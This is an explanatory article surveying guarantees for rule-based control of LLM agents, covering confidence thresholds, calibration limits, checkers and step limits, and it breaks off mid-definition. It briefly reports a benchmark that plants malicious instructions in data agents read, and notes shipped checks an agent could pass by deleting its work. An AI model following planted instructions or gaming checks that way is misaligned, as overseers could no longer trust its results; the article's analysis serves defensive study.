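# What can be proved about rule-based control of LLM agents

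## Rule-based agent policies and what a guarantee says

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program that carries out a task by repeatedly calling a language model and acting on the text it returns. When the text contains a request for a web search or a command, the program runs it and includes the result in the next call. Companies use such agents to answer customers' questions and change code, and some agents run for hundreds of steps with little supervision. Many developers write a handful of rules by hand to determine when the agent should answer, look something up, try again, ask a person or give up. A common kind of rule compares a number representing the model's confidence with a fixed threshold.

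These rules seldom come with a proof, though some properties are easy to prove. A developer can show from the code alone that the agent stops, or that it never takes an action on a forbidden list. But writing the rules carefully is not enough to establish that the agent's answers are right. The argument for this is short and concerns what such a proof may assume, but stating it precisely requires some definitions.

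### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) is a first-hand account of the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from the user's request and standing instructions, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final message, which may happen after one call to the model or after hundreds.

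So the model's output determines when the loop ends. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang et al., 2026) points out that such an exit is not a deterministic bound, since nothing in the code forces the model to stop requesting tools. Developers can have code make some of the decisions instead. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* separates workflows, in which code fixes the path in advance, from agents in the narrow sense, in which the model directs its own steps. It mentions that developers commonly add a maximum number of iterations even to these agents. A rule-based policy lies between a workflow and an agent in this sense, because the model writes the answers and search queries while code chooses the type of each step.

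Such a system consists of a controller, a model and an environment. The controller is the rule-based part, ordinary code that chooses the next kind of action from the state of the run. A run is everything one agent does on one task, from the request to the final action or stop (papers often write "trajectory"). The model is a black box that returns text. It is random, so the same prompt can produce different text on different calls. The environment is whatever the tools interact with, such as a search engine, a file system or a customer. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) describes the three as a feedback loop. At each step the controller builds a prompt from the current state, the model draws an action from a probability distribution that depends on that prompt, the environment returns an observation, and the controller updates the state. A better model makes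 mishaps rarer but does not change what the agent does after one, which depends on the controller.

The division of labour matters because code can guarantee things that sampling from a model cannot. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) gives the example of fetching a list of web pages and summarising each, which a three-line loop would do. When the model controls the loop in this example, the agent fetches the first page twice, leaves out the fifth, or stops early. A loop written in code to cover five pages runs five times. A strong model may well get the job right nearly every time, but nobody can prove that it will.

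### An agent with three thresholds and a step limit

Take an agent that answers customers' questions from a company's documents. On every call the model returns a candidate answer, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a search query in case the controller wants one. A confidence score is a number meant to show how likely an answer is to be right. It may be a figure the model states, a quantity computed from its token probabilities (the probabilities it assigns to each piece of text), or the agreement between several samples. The controller is a few lines long:

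```
steps = 0
while steps < 8:
    answer, score, query = model(history)
    steps = steps + 1
    if score >= 0.9: send answer and end
    if score < 0.6:  defer to a person and end
    history = history + search(query)
stop without an answer
```

The agent answers if the score is at least 0.9, searches if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and defers if it is below 0.6. Deferring means handing the task to a person or a stronger system instead of acting. The agent stops after eight steps if it has neither answered nor deferred.

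The numbers are invented, but published work uses rules of this form. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the general rule, which is to answer when the score reaches a threshold and otherwise abstain, verify or defer. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), the model scores each piece of information it would use, and the system commits to an answer only if the mean score reaches the threshold, with 0.90 as the main setting. In *An Interpretable Memory Decision Controller for LLM Agents Based on Three-Signal Complementarity* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues use three thresholds to map a single confidence value to four actions. Threshold rules are much older than language models. *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Chow's 1970 work for their use in classification, where the score approximates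 the true probability that the chosen class is correct. People who write such rules by hand for LLMs usually assume that this condition holds without checking it.

Suppose the agent handles 1,000 tasks. On 600 of them, the score reaches at least 0.9 within the eight steps, and the controller sends an answer. Of those answers, 510 are right and 90 are wrong. The other 400 tasks end in deferral or at the step limit.

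An agent's errors can be measured as a share of all tasks or of only the tasks on which it acts. If an agent receives 1,000 tasks, acts on 600 and is wrong on 90 of those, its wrong-action rate is 9% (90 of 1,000) and its error rate among acted tasks is 15% (90 of 600). The wrong-action rate is useful to a company budgeting for complaints per thousand questions, while the error rate among acted tasks is more relevant to a customer deciding whether to rely on an answer.

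The wrong-action rate equals the share of tasks acted on times the error rate among those tasks, here 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. A developer can therefore lower the wrong-action rate without improving a single answer. For example, adding another 1,000 tasks so hard that the agent defers on all of them halves the wrong-action rate to 4.5%, while the error rate among acted tasks stays at 15%. For this reason, *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) reports both coverage (the share of questions answered) and risk (the error rate among answered questions).

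A developer who wrote 0.9 into the code probably expected at most one in ten of the answers sent to be wrong. If the scores had been accurate, each answer sent would have had at most a 10% chance of being wrong, so the expected number of errors among 600 would have been at most 60. There were 90. Chance is a poor explanation, because if the answers were independent and each had a 10% chance of error, the standard deviation would be about 7, and 90 is four standard deviations above 60. Comparing the 9% figure with 10% would wrongly suggest that the agent met the developer's expectation, which concerned only answers sent, and 15% of those were wrong. The code applied the rule as written, but the scores were too high.

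### Property, assumptions and range

A guarantee consists of a property, the assumptions used to prove it, and a range, which is the set of cases or the kind of average over which the property holds. Published claims often state the property prominently but give the assumptions and range only in the details, so we go through the common properties using the example.

A safety property is a statement that some bad event does not happen in any run. In the example, one safety property is that the controller never sends an answer with a score below 0.9. A reader can verify this by reading the code, because the only line that sends an answer comes after the score is compared with 0.9. Another is that the agent uses no tool except search, which holds because the controller contains no code for calling any other.

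Termination is the property that every run ends. In the example, each pass through the loop adds one to a counter, and the loop stops when the counter reaches eight. This proves termination and also limits the run to eight model calls. Computer scientists class the explicit limit as a safety property too, because a ninth call would be an identifiable bad event. The claim that a run ends "eventually" is weaker, and no finite stretch of behaviour could refute it. Proving it usually requires a quantity that falls at every step and cannot fall forever, which here is the number of steps left. Both versions assume that every model call and every search returns. If a search hangs, the run hangs too, even if the counter is still below eight.

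Scores are calibrated if, for every score s, a fraction s of the answers given that score are right. If the example's scores were calibrated, at least 90% of the answers scored 0.9 or higher would be right. Only 510 of the 600 (85%) were right, so the scores are not calibrated.

An error bound is a statement that an error rate does not exceed a given number, for instance that at most 10% of the answers sent are wrong. Anyone who states a bound has to say which of the two error rates it limits.

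The false-alarm rate is the share of runs flagged as failing among those that would have succeeded. The step limit works as a crude alarm, and Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learn then Bet* that turn limits can stop runs that were on their way to success. If 550 runs would have succeeded without the limit and it stops 40 of them, its false-alarm rate is 40/550, or about 7%. As Chen and colleagues' formal model of a run shows, timing makes false alarms hard to avoid, because whether a run needed intervention depends on the whole run and the alarm has only the history so far.

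Exchangeability is assumed rather than proved. It holds when shuffling new tasks together with past ones would not change their joint distribution. If the 1,000 tasks came from the spring and the company launches a new product in the summer, the summer's questions are not exchangeable with the spring's, and the 15% may no longer describe them. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable tasks need not be independent.

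Guarantees that look alike can differ in their range, the set of runs they cover. "The controller makes at most eight model calls" covers every run, including runs on absurd inputs and runs that an attacker has arranged, and it involves no probability. "At most 10% of answers are wrong" cannot have that range unless no answer is ever wrong, so it must refer to an average or a probability, and it could refer to more than one.

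Developers usually obtain such a bound by choosing a threshold using a calibration set, a collection of past tasks with known outcomes. (Despite its name, a calibration set need not produce calibrated scores.) A marginal guarantee averages over both the new task and the draw of the calibration set. Suppose many teams each collect their own set and choose their own threshold. If half of them end up with an error rate of 5% and half with 15%, the average is 10%, so a marginal bound of 10% holds even though half the teams exceed it. A stronger kind of guarantee holds for most draws of the calibration set. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) describes it under its usual name, "probably approximately correct", or PAC. With a failure probability of 5%, on average at least 95 in 100 teams get a threshold that keeps the error rate on future tasks within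 the bound, but a team cannot tell from its own data whether it is one of them.

In practice, the gap between the two depends mostly on the amount of data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) covers methods that use past cases, called calibration cases, to build sets of candidate answers that contain the right one with a chosen probability. For the standard method, with independent data and no tied scores, the success rate that a given team gets follows a Beta distribution. At a target of 90%, the standard deviation of that rate is about three percentage points with 99 calibration cases and about one point with 999.

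Neither kind of guarantee covers each type of task separately. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) warns that a marginal guarantee can hold despite large differences between subgroups. In the example, the 90 errors might be 20 among 400 billing questions and 70 among 200 questions about refund law. The overall error rate among tasks the agent acted on would still be 15%, but it would be 5% for billing questions and 35% for questions about refund law.

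### A model that is always wrong and always confident

A theorem proved from the controller's code alone, with no assumption about the model, holds for any model the controller calls. One possible model gives a wrong answer to every question and reports a score of 0.99 each time. With that model, the example's controller sends the first answer it receives, because the score passes the comparison with 0.9, and the run ends. Every run ends within eight steps, sends no answer with a score below 0.9, and uses no forbidden tool, but every answer sent is wrong. The code alone therefore can't be used to prove that the share of right answers is above zero.

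We can also use this substitution argument to test a claimed guarantee. We replace the model with one that is always wrong and always confident, then check whether the guarantee still holds.

Stricter rules do not remove this problem. If the developer raises the threshold to 0.999, a possible model is always wrong and outputs a confidence of 1. If the controller also prompts the model to confirm its answer, a possible model gives a wrong answer and confirms it. In general, a rule of this kind reads only the model's outputs and sends an answer when they match certain patterns. For every such pattern, some possible model produces it with a wrong answer. The exceptions are controllers that never send an answer, which have an error rate of zero but are useless, and controllers that compare the answer with something the model did not produce, and therefore contain a checker.

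The argument does not depend on the bad model being likely, so it holds even if no such model exists or nobody would deploy one. Some real models are closer to it than one would like. Shen's smallest models state near-maximal confidence on multiple-choice questions and score near chance. A developer who replies "our model is not like that" has added an assumption that needs its own evidence. In the running example, the natural assumption was that the scores were calibrated, and it was false.

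In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) turn the same reasoning into a theorem. In their system the model acts by writing small programs, and before each program runs, a type checker rejects it if it could have effects of a kind that isn't permitted. Their proof treats the model as an arbitrary function from prompts to programs. It replaces each call to the model with an ordinary program that makes the same tool calls, then applies the programming language's existing guarantees for ordinary programs. The result therefore holds for every model, and it covers the tool calls an agent makes. One of their agents is allowed to write only bibliography entries that it has fetched from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. In a test it invented none of its 925 citations, while an ordinary agent invented 19 of 1,002. The theorem does not cover whether the tool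 calls are useful, and a model that was always wrong would, under the same policy, fill the file with real papers on the wrong subject.

In their security tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data an agent reads, all four models resisted every attack with the policies on and completed between 40.0% and 47.8% of the tasks. Without the policies, they resisted between 57.8% and 84.5% of the attacks and completed between 67.2% and 75.9% of the tasks. The theorem covers resistance to attacks but not task completion, which varied with the model and fell when the policies were on.

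It is easy to require that guarantees hold regardless of what the model does and then rely on an assumption about the model anyway. *Maestro Order* (2026), a design for a harness (the code around a model) meant to work with any model, does this. The first invariant it lists is that every calibrated confidence value equals the true log-odds of being right (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong). No harness code can enforce that. Developers have to fit the calibration on held-out data, so the reliability results are only as good as the fit.

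### What a correctness guarantee needs besides code

A guarantee of right answers requires more than the controller's rules. The known methods use a checker, repeated samples or labelled data, and substitution affects these methods differently.

A checker is a program that accepts a result only if it meets a stated specification. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) takes an example from a 2023 study in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange blocks. Its first plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems. A symbolic validator, which tests each plan against the rules of the task and the goal, lets only valid plans through, however bad the planner is. If the always-wrong model replaced GPT-4, no plan would pass, so the robot would do nothing and therefore make no errors. The checker must be independent of the planner. When the study used GPT-4 as the judge,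 it accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans.

Even with an independent checker, the guarantee covers only what the checker tests. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, prove that their system never marks a step as done without a recorded verdict from a separate checker, and that the model's own claim to have finished has no effect. They acknowledge that this proves only that a verdict exists, not that it is right. In their own catalogue of shipped agent tasks, they found 47 checks that could pass because the thing to be checked was missing, so an agent could pass them by deleting its work.

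Taking a majority vote over repeated samples helps if the model is right more often than not and its errors do not coincide. If each of three samples is right with probability 0.85, independently of the others, at least two of them are right with probability 0.94. If the three always err together, the probability stays at 0.85. The always-wrong model can give the same wrong answer three times, and the vote will select it. A theorem about voting therefore fails the substitution test and must state an assumption about the model.

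Labelled data can expose a bad model. The always-wrong model fails every calibration question, so a sound procedure for setting thresholds will not let the agent answer. Shen's procedure counts the errors among calibration questions above a threshold and computes an upper limit on the true error rate. The limit holds with a chosen probability, provided that future questions are independent draws from the same distribution. In the example, with the threshold fixed at 0.9 beforehand, 90 errors in 600 answers give an upper limit of about 17.6% at 95% confidence, which meets an error tolerance of 20% but not 10%. Shen tested eleven small models on two sets of questions, with 200 calibration questions for each set. The procedure found an acceptable threshold for three of the 22 combinations of model and question set at a tolerance of 20%, and for none at 10%.

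With labelled data, the certificate covers only the model that answered the calibration questions, so the timing of the substitution also matters. If the developer swaps in the always-wrong model after calibration and keeps the old threshold, that model passes the threshold on every task, and the upper limit of 17.6% does not apply to it.

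## Thresholds on the model's stated confidence

A rule such as "answer if the score is at least 0.9" limits errors only if the scores have a known relation to how often the answers are right. If the scores are calibrated, a limit on the error rate follows in two lines of algebra. Showing that they are calibrated is harder, and people who design controllers often set thresholds by trial on a small sample instead.

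### A controller with three signals and four actions

The controller that Zhang and colleagues published in September 2026 decides what an agent should do with notes retrieved from its memory. A search for similar text finds notes on the right subject, but they can be outdated or false. The controller runs after the search and before the model writes its answer. It uses three signals, each between 0 and 1. Relevance is the similarity between the question and the closest note. Reliability is the average similarity among the relevant notes, multiplied by (1 − the share of pairs that contradict each other)². If the average similarity is 0.8 and half the pairs conflict, reliability is 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.2. Risk depends on the subject, and questions about health, law or finance score at least 0.70.

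The controller turns each signal into a list of 16 numbers and adds the three lists, giving relevance the most weight and reversing risk so that a high risk lowers the total. The length of the combined list, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is the confidence C. The cosine of the angle between the combined list and the relevance list is the consistency α, which equals 1 when the two point the same way. The remaining rules are short:

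```
final = C * (0.3 + 0.7 * alpha)
if final >= 0.6:    use the notes             (Active)
elif final >= 0.4:  use them in a weaker form (Supp)
elif final >= 0.2:  answer without the notes  (Silent)
else:               refuse to answer          (Opt-Out)
```

With C = 0.7 and α = 0.95, the final value is 0.7 × 0.965 = 0.68 and the agent uses the notes. Zhang and colleagues describe the controller as having zero parameters, meaning it has no trained weights. They chose the signal weights by hand and tuned the thresholds on 80 questions per dataset.

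The proofs concern the geometry. They show, for example, that C rises with the weight of each signal as long as the signals stay out of the range where the formula flattens. The controller never reads the model's answer, so these results would hold even if the model were always wrong. They therefore don't establish how many answers are right, and the evidence for the controller comes from its tests.

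In those tests the memory held the correct answer to each question, some common wrong answers and two unrelated notes. Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, hallucinated on 53.0% of questions when it received all the notes, 23.3% with the controller and 23.0% with no notes at all. So the controller prevented nearly all the extra hallucinations caused by the bad notes, but the agent did no better overall than one without a memory. On high-risk questions the rate fell from 63.0% to zero because the controller made the agent refuse to answer.

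On a stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, the overall hallucination rate was 4.8% both with the controller and with all the notes supplied. This is a wrong-action rate, because the scoring counts refusals as safe, and 87.7% of the responses under the controller were refusals. If no response counted as both a refusal and a hallucination, the controller's error rate among acted tasks was about 39% (4.8/12.3).

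Zhang and colleagues report two failures. On 117 medical records where both risk and relevance were at least 0.70, the controller made the right decision about the notes only 55.6% of the time, because very high relevance had raised C enough to offset part of the reduction for risk. With so few records, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, so this result is consistent with tossing a coin. Over all 3,600 records, the controller was right 61.2% of the time, while always making the more common decision would have been right 58.1% of the time. The second failure is that 8.0% of answers were still hallucinations when the controller chose Active, the action for its highest confidence.

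No one could have predicted the 8.0% from the formula. A final value of 0.6 does not mean a 60% probability of any event, so a developer who wants a different error rate can only change the threshold and test again.

### What a threshold guarantees if the scores are calibrated

A calibrated score does have such a meaning. Let S be the score of an answer, and let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Calibration means that P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s for every score s that occurs. The controller acts when S is at least some threshold t. Averaging over all the scores that pass gives

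P(Y = 1 | S ≥ t) = E[S | S ≥ t] ≥ t,

because every score in the average is at least t. The error rate among acted tasks is therefore at most 1 − t.

Suppose a controller with a threshold of 0.9 sends 300 answers scored 0.90, 200 scored 0.95 and 100 scored 0.99. If the scores are calibrated, the expected number of errors is 30 + 10 + 1 = 41, or 6.8% of the 600. The expected error rate would reach the 10% limit only if every answer sent scored exactly 0.9.

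The customer-service agent from the first section exceeded that limit, getting 15% of its answers wrong, because the premise did not hold. For at least some scores of 0.9 or higher, the share of right answers was lower than the score.

The premise is also stronger than it looks for an agent that can search and try again. The scores must be calibrated among the answers the controller actually sends, and calibration at each step over all tasks does not ensure this. Take 100 tasks on which the model's second answer would get a score of 0.9, and suppose 90 of those answers would be right. If the agent has already answered 50 easy tasks at the first step, all ten errors may lie among the 50 that reach the second. The agent then sends 50 answers scored 0.9, and 20% of them are wrong. (Repeated checks cause trouble for alarms too, since a score calibrated at every step does not bound the chance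 of a false alarm somewhere in a long run.)

Calibration alone does not make a score useful. If a model is right on 70% of tasks and gives every answer a score of 0.7, its scores are perfectly calibrated, because 70% of the answers scored 0.7 are right. But the scores can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. In our example agent, 0.7 lies between the two thresholds, so the controller would search on every task until it reached the step limit and would never send an answer. If the threshold for answering were 0.7 or lower, it would answer every task.

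Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, show that every calibrated score divides the cases into groups and gives each case the true success rate of its group. The constant score puts all cases in one group. At the other extreme, the ideal score gives each case its own probability of success. Calibration requires only that the rates be right, so a developer also needs to know whether the groups separate good answers from bad ones.

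A common measure of that separation is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A constant score has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as random guessing. A score can separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If a model gives all its right answers 0.99 and all its wrong ones 0.95, the AUROC is 1, but a threshold of 0.9 accepts every wrong answer.

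### What it takes to prove calibration

A developer can try to establish calibration from labelled data. Ideally the guarantee would be distribution-free, meaning that it holds for any distribution of tasks, provided the labelled and future tasks are drawn independently from it. Gupta and colleagues prove that no useful guarantee of this kind exists for scores that vary continuously.

The reason is that a continuous score hardly ever takes the same value twice, so each score in the data comes with only one outcome, right or wrong. The data would look the same whether every answer had a 50% chance of being right, or half the scores always belonged to right answers and the other half to wrong ones in some irregular pattern. An interval that has to contain the true rate in both cases must be wide. If the guarantee may fail with probability 0.1, there is some distribution for which the interval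 is at least 0.4 wide on average, however many labels the developer collects, so the best possible accuracy is about plus or minus 0.2.

This rules out distribution-free guarantees for several popular corrections, including Platt scaling and temperature scaling, which fit a smooth curve from old scores to new ones. These corrections may work well in practice, but proving that they do requires an assumption about the shape of the true relationship between scores and accuracy. The impossibility result applies to scores computed from token probabilities, because they are in effect continuous. It does not apply to a model that states whole percentages, which can produce only 101 different scores, but estimating a separate rate for each score would take a lot of data.

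The developer can group the scores into bins and replace each score with the share of correct answers in its bin. This leaves only a few rates to estimate, and Hoeffding's inequality gives how many labels are enough for each. After n independent labels in a bin, the chance that the observed share differs from the true one by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²).

Suppose a developer wants ten bins, each accurate to within 0.05, with 95% confidence that all ten are accurate at once. Dividing the 5% chance of failure equally leaves 0.5% per bin, so n must satisfy

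2·exp(−2n × 0.05²) ≤ 0.005,

which gives n ≥ ln(400)/0.005, or about 1,200 labels per bin. That is 12,000 labels if the answers divide evenly among the bins. If one bin receives only 5% of the answers, filling it takes about 24,000. Halving the tolerance to 0.025 multiplies all these numbers by four. By the same inequality, the 80 questions that Zhang and colleagues used for tuning would determine a single success rate only to within about 15 percentage points.

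Gupta and colleagues set the edges of the bins from a separate part of the data so that each bin receives a similar number of answers. They also use a bound that takes the variance into account, which is tighter than Hoeffding's when nearly all the answers in a bin are right but looser when about half are. With ten bins and 1,200 labels in each, it gives about 0.039 for a bin in which 95% of the answers are right, compared with 0.05 from Hoeffding's.

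The remaining tolerance weakens the error limit. If each score is within ε of the true rate of correct answers, a threshold of t limits the error rate to 1 − t + ε among the tasks the agent acts on. With a tolerance of 0.05, a threshold of 0.9 guarantees only an error rate of at most 15%, and a developer who wants 10% must raise the threshold to 0.95. The labeled answers must also come from the same model, prompt and kind of task as the future answers. Gupta and colleagues extend the guarantee to a changed mix of tasks, but only if the developer knows or can estimate how much the frequency of each kind has changed. A developer who needs only one error bound can avoid much of this work by using the labels to set the threshold directly, without assuming that the scores match the true rates.

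### How stated confidence did in tests in 2026

Model developers publish little that would help set these thresholds. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) surveyed the technical reports of major models released after GPT-4, up to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no calibration metrics in any of them. The figures for newer models come from outside researchers and are fairly small.

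Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state its chance for each. The model then worked on them for about three weeks. Of the 87 conjectures that were clearly stated and still open, it settled nine (10.3%), with proofs checked in the proof assistant Lean. Its average stated chance was 61.7%.

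The stated chances still helped to rank the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70. A constant score of 10.3% would have been calibrated in hindsight and had a much smaller mean squared error (0.093 against 0.351), but it would not have helped in choosing which conjecture to attempt. Khaitan and colleagues measured forecasts made before the work began, which may be harder than judging a finished answer. Nine successes is also a small sample, especially as some of the solved problems shared a proof method.

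Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had agents answer 41 questions about financial documents three times each and rate their confidence in each finished answer from 0 to 100. When the agents' folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol rated all 123 of its answers at 90 or above, so a threshold of 90 would have removed none of its errors. The threshold would have worked as intended for Anthropic's Fable 5, which rated 97 of its 123 answers at 90 or above. Those answers were right 94.8% of the time, against about 69% for the rest.

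The same models behaved differently on a simple chart-reading quiz. GPT-5.6-sol and Fable 5 were both right 97.1% of the time, but GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence was 97.9 and Fable 5's was only 89.3. It would be risky to apply a correction fitted on one kind of task to another. Sánchez also found that some of the study's conclusions depended on how strictly the grader matched answers. Repeated runs of the same 41 questions are also weaker evidence than 123 different questions would be.

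The most favourable evidence comes from *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, which applies its threshold to the mean of several scores. On 817 multiple-choice questions designed to attract common misconceptions, a threshold of 0.90 lowered the average wrong-action rate of eleven models from 13.1% to 8.9%. The models still answered 87.6% of the questions, and the error rate among those they answered fell from 13.1% to 10.3%. Both rates fell for all eleven models. However, about 69% of the questions the models abstained on were ones they had answered correctly when they had to answer.

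The same threshold of 0.90 gave very different error rates on different questions. The 10.3% error rate is close to the 10% expected from calibrated confidence, but on 300 short-answer questions, five models had an error rate of 33.0% among the questions they answered, compared with 41.2% when they answered everything. These results fit the study's treatment of its threshold as a setting to tune and not as a probability.

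The table compares the observed error rates with 1 − t, the limit that would apply if each score were a calibrated probability of success.

| Test | Threshold | Limit if calibrated | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khaitan and colleagues, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, open conjectures | 0.80 | 20% | 67% (6 of 9) |
| Sánchez, GPT-5.6-sol, documents | 0.90 | 10% | 17.1% (of 123) |
| Sánchez, Fable 5, documents | 0.90 | 10% | 5.2% (of 97) |
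| *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, eleven models, multiple choice | 0.90 | 10% | 10.3% |
| *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, five models, short answers | 0.90 | 10% | 33.0% |

In most of these tests, a higher score meant a better chance of being right, but the error rate at a given score ranged from half the limit to more than three times the limit.

### Whether models act on their own confidence

A developer could try to replace the threshold by telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer and letting it decide whether to answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested this in January 2026 in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* Their prompts offered one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer, with λ between 0.1 and 100. If the model's confidence in its answer is c, its expected score from answering is c − (1 − c)λ, so it should answer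 only if c ≥ λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.9 for λ = 9.

The models went on answering nearly every question as the penalty rose, and telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the share of decisions at high penalties that agreed with the threshold applied to the model's own stated confidence ranged from 12% to 62% across models.

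Wang and colleagues then had ordinary code apply the threshold to the stated confidence. At high penalties this improved the results of all ten models. GPT-5-nano's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.688 to −0.004, and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.517 to −0.169. This is a good argument for putting the rule in the controller, but a program that always abstained would have scored zero and beaten all ten models. The formula gives the best decision only if the stated confidence, c, is accurate, and Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 0.888 on questions that it mostly got wrong.

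The same thing happens in the customer-service example. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, a threshold of 0.9 should at least break even, but the agent's 510 right and 90 wrong answers earn 510 − 810 = −300 points.

Models may respond better to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-5 mini questions about little-known facts, with one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and 0.4 for abstaining. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 left the error rate among answered questions almost unchanged (41.8% and 42.5%). Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 lowered it to 28.5%. The model's choices were still inconsistent with the payoffs, since it should not have answered any questions when abstaining earned 40 points and answering earned at most one.

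The full prompt also asks for a confidence score and adds some principles about honesty. With it, GPT-5 mini answered 56.4% of the questions and got 35.5% of those wrong, compared with 53.3% wrong when it answered nearly everything. Keeping the same number of answers, but choosing those with the highest stated confidence, did slightly better, with 32.3% wrong. For the other two models in the main comparison, the prompt did better than the ranking by confidence, so neither method is clearly better.

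Zong and colleagues also compared stated confidence with token probabilities for one open model, Llama 3 8B. Of the 44.7% of answers with the highest stated confidence, 57.1% were wrong, compared with 60.5% when the same share was chosen by token probability. Token probabilities were closer to the true success rates, differing from them by 0.443 on average, while stated confidence differed by 0.533. Both gaps are far too large for a threshold on either score to be read as a minimum probability that an answer is correct.

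### Agreement between samples, and what happens after doubt

The third kind of score is the agreement between several sampled answers. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, reports a case where this worked well. On 236 school arithmetic problems, the most common of four answers was right 83.5% of the time. On the 60% of problems with the highest agreement, it was right about 97% of the time.

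Agreement among a model's answers doesn't show that they are right if the model makes the same mistake each time. *Cognitive Friction* (Di Gioia, 2026) reports a small experiment in which this happened. It used 25 documents about invented countries, people and discoveries, so that GPT-4.1 could not know any of the answers without looking them up. For each of 60 questions, the controller took five answers and measured how much they varied. It then estimated how much a search would reduce the variation, and searched only if the reduction was large enough to justify searching. If all five answers agreed, there was no variation to reduce, so the controller answered without searching. It did this on five questions and got all five wrong.

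The design made that last result certain, since any answer without a search was bound to be wrong. The model agreed with itself on five of the 60 questions whose answers it could not know, and this is the informative figure. With such a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 18%. The experiment does show clearly how the failure happens, because the rule skipped the search in exactly the cases where the model was consistently wrong. Di Gioia attributes the errors to the measure of uncertainty, not to the stopping rule, but an agent using that rule needs both to work.

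It remains unclear whether agreement between samples or token probability is the better signal. Sethi compared several signals on the same 60 arithmetic answers and found an AUROC of 0.821 for token probability and 0.750 for agreement. But only four of the 60 answers were wrong, and the 95% interval for token probability runs from 0.475 to 1.

Sethi's main point is that a score may rank answers well, and may support abstaining on the worst of them, without helping the agent find better ones. If the controller replaces doubtful answers, the change in accuracy is the share of tasks on which the replacement corrects a wrong answer minus the share on which it turns a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose the controller retries 200 of 1,000 tasks, 80 of which had wrong answers. If retrying corrects a quarter of the 80 wrong answers and loses a tenth of the 120 right ones, the agent gains 20 right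 answers and loses 12, so 200 extra attempts produce a net gain of eight.

In one of Sethi's experiments, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, carried out 30 household tasks in a text simulation. A controller checked each step by rewording the prompt and seeing whether the model proposed the same action. The agreement scores separated successful runs from failed ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.990, but the agent succeeded on the same 11 tasks as it did without the checks and made 4.6 times as many calls to the model.

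## Step limits and the proof that a loop stops

A controller that searches or retries whenever a score is low needs a separate rule to make it stop, because the score may stay low forever. That rule is usually a limit on the number of steps, such as the customer-service agent's limit of eight, and the proof that it works requires no assumption about what the model writes. Some researchers have also tried to prove that an agent's answers stop changing on their own, but one of them has since withdrawn the claim.

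### A writer, a critic and four ways to stop

*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) studies a common design in which a language model acts as both writer and critic. The writer drafts an answer from a question and some retrieved passages, the critic comments on the draft, and the writer revises it. Developers usually run this loop for a fixed number of rounds and return the last draft. That wastes money if the draft stops changing after round two, so Shrivastava's controller also uses the drafts to decide when to stop.

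It computes two numbers in each round. The semantic distance measures how much the meaning has changed since the previous draft. A small local model turns each draft into a list of 384 numbers, and the distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so it is near zero when the drafts mean nearly the same thing. The quality score runs from 0 to 1 and comes from a judge, a further use of a language model, which rates such things as whether the passages support the draft. The controller then applies these rules in order:

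1. In round 1, continue, because there is no earlier draft to compare.
2. Stop if the critic's latest comment begins with "APPROVED".
3. Stop if the distance has been below 0.06 for two rounds in a row.
4. Stop if the quality score failed to rise (this rule applies only after a warm-up period).
5. Stop if the round number has reached the limit.
6. Otherwise continue.

One of the test questions was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera, and the answer is "no". The distances in rounds two, three and four were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the distance rule ended the run at round four of a possible six. By then the draft had grown from 16 words to 162.

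An earlier version of the project claimed that each round is a contraction. A function f is a contraction if there is a fixed factor c < 1 such that, for any two inputs x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ c·|x − y|.

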